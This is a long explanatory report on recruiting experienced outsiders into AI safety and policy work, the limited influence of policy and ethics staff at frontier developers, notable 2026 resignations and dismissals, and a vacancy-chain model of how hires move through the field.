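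Selection involves written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) requires knowledge of a technology but not policy experience. Candidates can show that knowledge through a job, research, policy writing or serious private study. The bank lawyer, by contrast, knows how rules work but little about the technology. TechCongress, a similar scheme, also recruits technologists and placed 15 of them in House and Senate offices in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

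Horizon says nearly all its fellows find a host and over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time work in policy and government. When Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* assessed the organisation, Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, and all who had finished were still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, was recommending Horizon to them but still said it was too early to judge the effect on careers. That effect is still hard to judge because people who compete for a year in a congressional office already want to work in policy, and some would have got there anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a much better estimate.

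Horizon also has political critics. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described its extensive ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. It also reported that some fellows had worked on policies the movement cares about. Some overlap is bound to happen when an organisation places AI experts in government, so it proves little. Ball joined Horizon's workshop partner, a think tank, as a senior fellow after working on Trump's AI plan, so Horizon isn't simply recruiting for one party. But although host offices direct the fellows' work, Horizon chooses whom to train and pays them. Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House raised the same worry about outside influence, and a fellowship that puts senior people close to decisions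 will make it stronger.

### Referrals

Once the lawyer has some knowledge and perhaps a programme on her CV, she needs an employer to notice her. In the team's first round of interviews, four employers said they most often hired for generalist roles through personal connections, and most of the others implied it. For example, a candidate might have met someone at a conference, or a departing employee might suggest a friend.

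Referrals save employers a lot of reading. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, which would take about 56 hours to read at five minutes each. Applicants and employers put the time spent on each application at anywhere from 30 seconds to five minutes. Someone who spends 30 seconds is unlikely to work out how fifteen years in bank regulation might be useful, but a colleague's recommendation can persuade them to talk to the candidate anyway.

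Organisations across AI governance ask GovAI to recommend people, and it wanted its new talent manager to run and expand that work. Its alumni, affiliates and staff include people with experience at the National Security Council, the Senate, RAND and the Heritage Foundation, so a fellowship also introduces people to a large network. For an outsider, this may be the most valuable part of the fellowship.

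Hiring through personal networks works for employers who already know suitable candidates. The head of one small research organisation said that hiring wasn't among its main problems and that a referral had filled its latest operations vacancy. Others described drawbacks. Some researchers had become managers out of duty and were learning to manage as they went. At one organisation, people with research backgrounds ran operations, and colleagues had to correct their work.

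Outsiders also run into assumptions about their old jobs. One person with more than twenty years in public health, mostly in American government, reported hearing from several people that former officials were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety. Developers evidently disagree, since they have hired dozens of former officials, but they did so mostly to gain knowledge of government. A small non-profit may instead need someone to build its systems from nothing, and it would do better to ask candidates what they have built than to guess from their former employer.

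### Work tests and interviews

A work test is a sample of the job, timed and sometimes paid. GovAI gives one between the written application and the interviews. Employers in the team's first round disagreed about much else but nearly agreed that work tests were the best way to hire for operations roles.

Work tests should help someone like a bank lawyer, since an employer who can't interpret her CV can still judge her memo. One organisation found that candidates with impressive careers in operations did poorly in its trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well, setting priorities sensibly and showing independent judgement. But a bad test can mislead. One applicant was tested on different skills from those the job description centred on.

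The hiring process can also be very long. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who wasn't familiar with the earlier work. In the team's hypothetical example, 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, and the 499 who don't get it waste 1,996 hours in total. Even half that would be a large loss of time.

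Many people give up around this stage. Seven of the professionals in the second round no longer felt able to keep investing in the move. Seven interviewees, not necessarily the same ones, complained about the lack of feedback, which left candidates unable to tell whether they lacked a skill, had described it badly or had applied at the wrong time. One organisation had tried sending group feedback to everyone it rejected at a given stage. This takes little effort and would at least tell the lawyer whether to try again.

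Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than fill it with the wrong person. Several applicants found this odd in a field where people believe they have little time and grantmakers take large risks. The caution makes more sense for a senior policy job than for most, because a think tank's policy director represents it to officials, and a few bad meetings can damage its access to them for years. It makes less sense for an operations manager, whose mistakes an organisation can usually fix. Even for a policy director, a fixed-term contract would limit the damage from a bad hire with much less effort than eight months of interviews.

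### The first post

Few of the 18 applicants' stories had a clear outcome. Three interviewees had won a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the move while supporting families. Five had started something of their own, such as a consultancy or a paid service, after months of applications, and three more were considering it.

The way employers define a job can make a first post hard to find. Five interviewees described vacancies that bundled several unrelated jobs into one. Others found that the field used its own words for jobs that have standard names elsewhere, so a specialist searching by the usual title wouldn't see them. One person with about fifteen years in senior digital product work had talked to organisations that couldn't think of any use for those skills.

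Pay also pushes people elsewhere. GovAI expected to pay its talent manager between £83,000 and £105,000 in London, which is decent but probably a cut for a commercial lawyer. Someone taking a training course with other professionals who had 20 to 30 years' experience wrote that moving into corporate AI governance, which mostly means helping ordinary companies manage the AI they use, would be easier and probably better paid. The applicant was holding out for AI safety because it seemed more useful, but others will take the easier job, and their employers are unlikely to count them as dropouts from AI safety.

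### Does context matter more than experience?

Several employers in the team's first round said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks to do most generalist jobs. Judgement, outside relationships and experience of running things take years to build, sometimes decades. If these employers are right, organisations should hire experienced outsiders and teach them the subject.

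The best example comes from an organisation that hired a senior professional with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions. By its account, this person learned enough about the subject within weeks and went on to make the organisation far more efficient. This is only one case, and hires who never learned the subject may not have come up.

Short training programmes give the claim some indirect support. GovAI gives professionals eight part-time weeks to gain an informed understanding of AI governance, and Horizon trains its fellows part-time for about three months before they start work. The people who run these programmes evidently think this is enough to begin with. But a host office supervises its Horizon fellows, whereas a senior hire may have nobody above them who knows the subject better.

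One sceptic, who had run a small AI safety group, argued that people in the field have very different worldviews, and that a newcomer can reduce these to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they understand them. An organisation that hires such a person may have to limit how far they can rise. Another sceptic doubted that anyone could reach a good level in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, which few employers provide. Employers disagreed about research managers. One said they need a research background, and another said seniority matters more.

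The organisers of the Generator Residency argue that an experienced professional without a background in AI safety is usually good enough for work in finance, law or human resources. But they think someone running programmes or choosing people needs to know the field in detail, because the job is to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss.

Much the same distinction applies to policy jobs. Someone who already knows a state's legislators can probably learn a developer's position on a transparency bill in a few weeks, and OpenAI seems to have hired its regional leads on that basis. Frontier policy takes longer to learn, because a person who has to say whether a model's test results justify releasing it must know what the tests can miss. The bank lawyer is somewhere in between. She already knows how companies behave when an examiner is coming, which is rare and useful in a field where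 people want outside audits, but she'd need technical colleagues to tell her what to examine.

Employers also want commitment, which is harder to test than knowledge. GovAI asks fellows for "a serious interest in using your career" to help the world through the transition to advanced AI. Some employers put commitment first because they think they can teach the subject but not the motive. Others believe that anyone who applies at a non-profit's salary has already shown it. That argument is reasonable for an institute but doesn't work for a frontier developer, where a new policy lead may be paid partly in valuable shares.

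Interviewers often mistake familiarity with the community for commitment. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested whether a candidate had attended certain events or used certain terms. A lawyer who has worried about AI for years but never gone to the right conference would do worse on these questions than a less sincere candidate who knew the vocabulary. Asking what someone has given up, or what they would refuse to do for an employer, seems a better test, though candidates can rehearse those answers too.

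Employers also see more good candidates when they demand less context and accept some learning on the job. The residency's organisers said that advertisements for non-research jobs often attracted hundreds of applicants but no more than five who met the basic requirements, which included meaningful knowledge of AI safety. By contrast, one hiring manager in the team's second round regularly found at least 20 people who looked ready for the next stage, though these were different organisations with different vacancies.

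Nobody has tested whether outsiders with less context do worse once hired, or whether insiders with less experience do. GovAI wants its new manager to assess whether each pilot moves people into the field better than the alternatives. A senior visitor scheme would be a good place to start testing this, especially if GovAI asked later employers how the visitors had done after a year. But with only a few visitors at a time, it would take several years to learn much.

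## What policy and ethics staff can change once hired, and why they leave

If a developer hires the bank lawyer, she can influence what it does mainly by writing its safety rules, taking part in approving releases, drafting its positions on bills, persuading executives or threatening to resign. Her superiors can overrule her on almost any of these, and several well-known people have left developers after losing an argument.

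### Writing the safety framework

Staff who draft a developer's safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, help choose the tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities that colleagues then apply to successive releases. In three and a half years at OpenAI, for example, David Robinson helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

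A framework works only if it is specific and the people building the models think it applies to them. Many companies' frameworks aren't specific enough. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. One of those studies, a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, found that firms struggled to use the guidelines that big technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines didn't match the stages of building a system.

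The second condition is harder to meet. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers' work with a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI practices. The researchers had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on meetings and interviewing two governance staff and three data scientists, they decided that the staff's reluctance to engage was a bigger problem than the tools. This was a single organisation, but the problem resembles that of bank traders ignoring a compliance manual.

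Executives and the board can rewrite a framework whenever they like. Anthropic once pledged in its framework to stop training a model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, though some outsiders had taken the pledge as unconditional. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and a section on outside review of the company's risk reports.

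California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and staff who draft one can now warn colleagues that the company could be fined for ignoring it. That risk also gives the company's other lawyers a reason to make the wording vaguer.

### Approving a release

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends how to classify a model's capabilities and which safeguards it needs, but the company's leaders make the decision. Employees may ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive details, so someone who disagrees can find out what the group advised. Openly disagreeing is riskier, because the company's policy on raising concerns guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. For that reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 25% for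 a "strong speak-up culture".

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) explains. The law doesn't give any reviewer a veto.

A review can change a release only if it happens early enough for the company to act on it. Many studies in the literature review by Deng and colleagues describe staff who had too little time for proper tests because they had to work within product teams' timetables and budgets. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Few of these studies were about frontier developers, but the same pressure exists there. A policy lead who gets the testing dates into the launch plan probably has more influence than one who attends the final meeting.

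### Drafting positions on bills

Policy staff usually write the first draft of a company's letter on a bill. They have the most influence when the bill is new and technical and executives haven't yet formed a view. Staff then work out what "catastrophic risk" would cover or which models a threshold would catch, and executives may well accept their answer. Executives are less likely to defer to staff once a bill threatens revenue or a launch date. One interview with the chief executive, or a founder's large donation to the other side, can also undercut the letter.

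Passing a bill can also help staff inside the company. Deng and colleagues found that existing and expected regulation gave staff a strong argument for putting money and people into responsible-AI work, because they could present it as a condition of doing business. This argument worked best in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Staff who help pass a transparency law may therefore also help their colleagues get funding, which gives them another reason to support it.

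### Persuading executives

Most research on ethics staff is about persuasion, since they rarely have the authority to give orders. The early studies found that these staff struggled to persuade people.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who either had ethics in their formal role or had taken it up as a personal mission. All worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a substantial presence in California. Metcalf and colleagues called them "ethics owners", after the corporate term for the person responsible for a project across departments. Fifteen were team leaders or had some responsibility for ethics in their job title, but the interviewees still struggled to say how their companies defined ethics or where in the hierarchy the job belonged. Some companies were unsure whether an ethics owner should report to an executive focused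 on internal matters, such as the chief technical officer, or one who deals with outsiders, such as the chief legal counsel.

Nearly all the ethics owners Metcalf and colleagues interviewed cited outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. If executives see it that way, an ethics owner will have the most influence just after a scandal, and she should get her rule written down before attention fades. The researchers concluded that the industry risked absorbing ethics into its older beliefs in merit, technical solutions and markets.

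For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed practitioners at major companies that developed or used AI, asking which organisational structures helped responsible-AI work, which hindered it, and how a company could move from one to the other. This was a useful change of question because it treats a failed ethics programme as a fault in the company's structure rather than a lack of courage in the person running it.

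Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked on machine learning without an ethics remit, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. The ethics staff found product teams friendly. Engineers told them they would be happy to help, and then the recommendations went nowhere, for three main reasons:

- Power in these companies centred on launching products, so colleagues tended to drop anything that might delay a launch.
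- Companies rewarded staff for results they could measure, and nobody could easily measure a harm that hadn't happened.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships on which ethics staff relied.

With little support from the company, people who raised problems bore the risk personally. That risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, whom AI ethics is supposed to protect. Of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted, many declined to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and four who agreed refused to be recorded. Those who declined may have had better or worse experiences than those who took part, but their reasons fit the finding that speaking up was risky.

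Later research contradicts part of this picture. According to the 2026 review, studies from 2019 to 2022 usually described lone advocates improvising. Many studies since 2023 have described dedicated jobs, tests that start earlier in a project and, at some firms, documentation that counts towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and the practitioners reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

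However, more than 120 of the 161 papers mentioned that companies put other AI development ahead of responsible AI work, and papers from 2024 and 2025 were still finding this. Policy posts were among the scarcest, and the people in them often lacked job security. Even mid-level and senior leaders in charge of responsible AI often spent their hiring budgets on product and model development, so appointing an experienced leader doesn't guarantee that the work gets staff.

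The number of papers that mention a problem doesn't show how common it is. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company employs responsible-AI staff and sells AI products. If that biased them, it would probably have made their account more favorable than it is.

Staff persuade executives by appealing to the company's reputation, its customers or the law. Several reviewed studies warn that this can turn the work into public relations. A policy lead who has always argued that safety is good for business will also have few arguments left when it isn't.

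### Threatening to resign

A threat to resign works if the company would rather change its mind than lose the person. Google did not change its mind for Timnit Gebru in December 2020, although she co-led its Ethical AI team and was one of the best-known researchers in her field. She had written a paper with colleagues on the risks of large language models, and managers wanted her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. The company said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her.

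The number of staff who object matters more than how well known they are. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

The biggest threat of this kind came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. About 95% of the staff signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He was back within days. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, several people known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed, including Jan Leike, though he did call on the board to resign. The staff showed that they could overturn a decision,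 in this case one made by the body meant to oversee the company.

Resigning can cost a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up shares so that he could criticise the company later. Senior policy staff hold shares too, so their threats to leave are less credible, but their resignations are probably more impressive.

### Closed teams

OpenAI has closed two teams that worked on long-term risk, and there is a dispute about a third.

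OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian report drawing on CNBC. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work more deeply across its research. Six other people known for their safety concerns had also left the company, two of them reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks.

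OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, whose job was to judge the company's readiness for AGI, when Brundage left in October 2024. He wanted to publish more freely and work independently, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI. He left on friendlier terms than Leike, and OpenAI said it supported his decision to do his research outside the industry.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and had moved senior members to teams on areas such as cyber and biological threats. The reported reason was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI denied disbanding the team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said that research leaders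 for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (ETV Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*).

Both accounts describe senior people working on separate risks but disagree about whether those people still form a team. The difference matters if nobody below Jain is now responsible for looking at all the risks together. The Financial Times also reported that Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, and Chloe Bakalar, the ethics chief, had recently left. Several commercial executives had left too, so the departures alone don't show that OpenAI was turning against safety.

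### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

In February two researchers left two developers in the same week, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would encourage the company to make users dependent on the product. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was "in peril" and that it was hard to ensure an organisation's principles guided its actions. Outsiders can check the business decision Hitzig objected to, but Sharma's complaint is harder to assess.

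The most serious dispute began around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were safety researchers, but some of their work was close to frontier policy. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring.

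OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told, without details or anything in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

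In an open letter, the three fired OpenAI safety researchers said they had coordinated with board members and top executives when talking to outsiders, and that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI replied that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors (full statement in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

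Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published what its investigation found. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Either way, the dismissals leave OpenAI staff who work with outside evaluators guessing which conversations might count as a breach, so they are safer saying less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down what these staff may share and by keeping its promise on outside assessors.

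Robinson resigned later that month. He argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI fixed safety problems after they appeared, although the stakes called for the kind of care taken in nuclear power and aviation. According to Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*, he wanted AI companies to use those industries' expertise, and new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching. OpenAI answered that it holds back models or pauses training when it needs to slow down.

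Robinson had written the rules and edited the reports, which are two of the strongest ways a policy specialist can bring about change. He accepted that perhaps he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but thought the pace of work made that nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. This is only his side, and people who are content with their employer seldom write essays about it. Even so, his account matches what ethics staff elsewhere had been saying about launches in interviews since 2019.

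Employees who want to warn the public without resigning have had little protection. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Cuéllar co-led before joining Anthropic, noted that American whistleblower protections are generally stronger for government employees than for private-sector employees, although private companies build most frontier models. SB 53 has since added some protection in California.

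### When staff changed something

Successes are harder to find, partly because a release that a policy lead delayed by a month doesn't make the news. The clearest recent one is the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI let METR look into the break-in and METR revealed how large it was. Korbak and his colleagues did much of the internal work that made this possible, which makes what happened to them more discouraging.

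Other successes are smaller. An ethics owner in the 2019 study used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to write practical guidance for a software company on turning away problematic customers. Some staff in later studies got bias tests into early product planning. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 in 2019 also belongs here, since Clark and Brundage worked on policy there at the time, though it isn't clear how much of the decision was theirs.

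These changes seem to have lasted longest when staff turned them into routines, such as a customer check or a test of every product. Such routines are modest compared with a promise to halt training, but executives have less reason to revoke them.

### Does a position follow the person?

Rachel Appleton led federal affairs at Anthropic, where she pressed Congress to require transparency from developers of advanced models because of national-security risks. By November 2026 she was leading government relations for the Americas at Reflection AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026). Reflection publishes its models' weights (their numerical settings) so that anyone can download, run and modify the models, while Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private.

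The two companies' positions overlap, so this is not simply a change of sides. Reflection has a published safety framework, and on 5 November it reported on tests of its model Beam for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It rated the added risk as "limited" in all four categories it assessed. A law requiring developers to publish such reports would make mandatory something Reflection already does.

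They are more likely to disagree about what happens after a release. Reflection acknowledges that users can remove a model's safeguards once they have the weights. Its framework allows it to withhold a model if the risks would be severe and irreversible, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. A duty to shut down a model is under discussion in California, and Broadband Breakfast asked what it would mean for weights already in circulation. A company that runs its models on servers it controls could comply far more easily. A lobbyist whose own views stayed the same could therefore support a transparency bill for both employers but have to oppose a shutdown duty for only one of them.

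Reflection also has products to sell to the government. On 2 December, Accenture Federal Services announced a partnership to spread Reflection's open-weight models across federal agencies. Reflection's head of government relations will have to keep that business in mind, as her counterpart at Anthropic does with its Pentagon business.

None of this shows what Appleton herself thinks. A federal disclosure lists her as one of Reflection's lobbyists on AI governance and open models, and a registered lobbyist speaks for the client. Her published remarks don't help much either. In 2024, while at Anthropic, she called the exception for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act "fairly narrow", but she was explaining the law, not saying whether the exception should be wider.

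The companies' positions are easier to follow. Anthropic still offers governments a proposal for dealing with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, so its policy didn't depend on Appleton being there to argue for it. If Reflection began asking Congress to impose transparency duties on open-weight developers, that would be weak evidence that she had brought the idea with her. A company that already publishes its test results might want its competitors to do the same anyway.

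Brundage is a better example of someone who took a policy position with him when he left. He now campaigns for outside audits, drawing on what he learned at OpenAI. People in government affairs can seldom do the same, but they still know which senators care about transparency and which objections killed the last bill. Reflection can now use what Appleton learned while working for Anthropic.

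## What one hire adds to the field and what it takes away

Appleton's move to Reflection presumably left Anthropic with a job to fill. If Anthropic replaces her with someone from a think tank, the think tank then has a job to fill too. Each hire from within the field creates another opening, until an employer hires someone from outside AI policy or leaves the job unfilled. Researchers call this series of openings a vacancy chain. A developer can therefore hire ten senior people while the field grows by far fewer than ten.

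### Following the openings

The sociologist Harrison White set out the idea of vacancy chains in a 1970 book and applied it to clergy and parishes. *Job Vacancy Chains in Metropolitan Labor Markets* (Persky, Felsenstein and Carlson, 2002) mentions later studies of football coaches, orchestra musicians and hermit crabs, which move into larger empty shells as they grow.

In a simple version for AI policy, every opening ends in one of three ways:

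- With probability p, someone already in the field takes the job and leaves their old post open.
- With probability e, an outsider takes it and the chain stops.
- With probability c, the employer closes the post and the chain stops.

The three probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a developer creates a new senior post, which is the first opening. The chance that it leads to a second is p, the chance that it leads to a third is p × p, and so on. The expected number of openings, including the first, is

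1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p).

The field grows only when an opening brings in an outsider, which happens with probability e for each opening. The expected gain from one new post is therefore e/(1 − p) people.

In an invented example, an opening has a 0.7 chance (p) of going to someone already in the field, whose old post then opens, a 0.2 chance (e) of going to someone from outside, and a 0.1 chance (c) of being closed by the employer. One new post then leads to about 3.3 openings, including its own. It adds about 0.67 of a person to the field on average, because there is a one-in-three chance that the chain ends with an employer closing a post. If each opening lasts four months, posts stand empty for about 13 months in total. Four of those months belong to the new post, whose work nobody was doing before, so the existing posts lose about nine.

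Persky and colleagues derive the same 1/(1 − p) slightly differently. They assume that someone is certain to take the new job, and they count only vacancies that employers fill. On that assumption, the gain in the invented example would be 0.74 of a person.

These are averages. Three chains in ten would stop at the first opening, while more than one in ten would go past six. Different probabilities also change the answer in different ways:

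| Invented case | p | e | c | Openings | People gained | Months empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.67 | 13 |
| Fewer insiders take the jobs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 7 |
| Employers close more posts | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 13 |

The first two rows have the same gain because in both, a vacancy is twice as likely to be filled by an outsider as to be closed. Long chains take more time, but they don't make the field smaller. The field gains less than one person only when employers give up on a post, which happens more often in the third row.

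A developer can also choose whom to hire first. On the original figures, hiring an outsider adds one person to the field and creates no vacancies elsewhere, while hiring an insider adds 0.67 of a person on average and leaves other employers' posts empty for about 13 months. But the outsider may need months to learn the subject, and employers disagree about how many.

Nobody seems to have measured p, e or c for AI policy, but figures from other labour markets suggest that chains are common. Mercan and Schoefer (2020) report in *Jobs and Matches* that employers class 56% of vacancies as replacing someone who quit, so employers often refill posts when people leave. Persky and colleagues cite a German estimate that movement along such chains accounts for half of job changes when labour is scarce and less than a tenth when it is plentiful. Chains are shorter when labour is plentiful because employers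 can hire unemployed people, who leave no post to fill.

The Revolving Door Project's list of former Biden officials includes political appointees who lost their jobs when the administration ended in January 2025. A developer that hired one of them afterwards didn't take anyone out of the federal government, so that person counts as an outsider in the model, however well known they are in Washington. The developer may still have kept them from joining a think tank or a state government. But the hires that critics list most often probably took fewer people from the federal government than the recruitment of officials who were still in their posts.

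The net effect of hiring senior people is also harder to work out, because they often have more than one role. When Cuéllar joined Anthropic, he gave up a seat on its Long-Term Benefit Trust and a Stanford directorship he had agreed to take, so one hire left two openings. Ball stayed at the Foundation for American Innovation as a non-resident fellow, so the foundation had less to replace.

### The same number of people, doing different work

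Persky and colleagues measured each worker's gain from a move as the difference between the new wage and the old one. In one illustration, each job pays 80% of the wage of the job above it, and p is 0.7. A new job then raises workers' pay by a total of about 45% of its own wage. The person who takes the job gains 20% of that wage, and people further down the chain gain the rest.

The same method can help estimate the public value of a move if we drop the assumption that every move is a gain. Persky and colleagues could make that assumption because people usually change jobs to earn more. In AI policy, a better-paid job may be worth less to the public than the one its holder left.

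Suppose an official's work is worth 10 points a year to the public and her deputy's is worth 5. These numbers are invented too. A developer hires the official, the deputy takes over her job and does work worth 7 points, and an outsider does the deputy's old job at 4. The agency's work falls from 15 points to 11, so the public gains if the official's work at the developer is worth more than 4. If the agency never fills the deputy's old job, the official's new work has to be worth more than 8. If the agency closes the official's post and the deputy stays where he is, she has to do more good at the developer than she did in government.

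So even an excellent job at a developer may not justify the move when the agency is short of good candidates to fill the post, though a fairly ordinary one can when the agency has them. Outsiders can seldom judge how much good someone does inside a company, but they can often find out whether the agency filled the post.

### Thomas Lind and the cyber director's office

Thomas Lind left the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director in 2026, when it was short of people. Congress created the office in 2021 to coordinate the government's cyber defence. Lind was the director's senior adviser and led policy across the office. He had previously held leadership posts at the National Security Agency, where he specialised in Chinese cyber operations, counterintelligence and foreign influence, according to *Thomas Lind*, a profile by INSA, an intelligence and national-security association.

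Lind helped draft Trump's June executive order on AI security and took part in consultations with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Adevărul's *Administrația Trump, lovită de un val de demisii*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico. It says people considered him one of the most technically able officials in his office. The order gave the office and other agencies a few weeks to start protecting networks against hacking with the most advanced models. News of his plan to leave came out within days of the signing. Axios wrote that his exit was "further depleting the Trump administration of technical expertise."

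His deputy, Alexandra Seymour, had left a week earlier, so the person most likely to replace him was already gone. Adevărul reported that the office had about 36 staff, although it could have had up to 75, and that morale was low. A vacancy there was therefore more likely than most to stay empty.

Politico's sources said that Lind wanted to spend more time with his family. In November, The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Official Abruptly Ditches White House* reported that he had left for an opening at OpenAI. Freedom Bunker's *Trump's Cyber Chief Quits* (2026), a post on a minor site that cites Axios, says he started there in October. The accounts would be consistent if he took a few months off and then accepted an offer.

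How much the public lost depends on what OpenAI has him do. The order he helped write, which affects OpenAI, was meant to let the government see more of new models before their release. If he prepares the company for government testing, agencies get a counterpart who knows what they need. If he works on sales to intelligence agencies, the public gets back little of the expertise it lost. He also sat in on the government's talks with Google and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main competitors. He presumably has to keep what he heard there confidential, but companies may be a little less frank with officials they expect to join a rival.

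A separate chain of job moves began at the same office in November, when the director, Sean Cairncross, left and the administration chose Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, to succeed him. Davies had earlier been a senior cyber executive at companies including Unilever, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal reporter's story carried by Hindustan Times. Cairncross had told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. A person familiar with the change said Trump had supported firing him for that reason. Axios' sources said instead that he didn't want to serve another two years.

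Davies' appointment moves expertise from the Pentagon to the office, and the Pentagon now needs a new chief information officer. The total number of officials stays the same, but since both employers are in government, the public may well gain if the White House job matters more. The director's job also requires Senate confirmation, and Freedom Bunker noted that the Republican Senate had only about six weeks left to act. Posts like this can stay empty much longer than the four months in the invented example.

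All this happened while airlines, banks and technology companies were having a run of outages, which Hindustan Times attributed to patches for weaknesses that AI had found. Officials were struggling to explain the failures to Congress. There is no evidence that Lind would have handled them better, but it was a bad time to have few people who understood the subject.

### What the employer buys

An employer might want a former official for contacts or for knowledge, and the difference matters to the public. A company can use knowledge of how government works to follow rules as well as to fight them, while contacts mainly help it get a hearing that others don't get.

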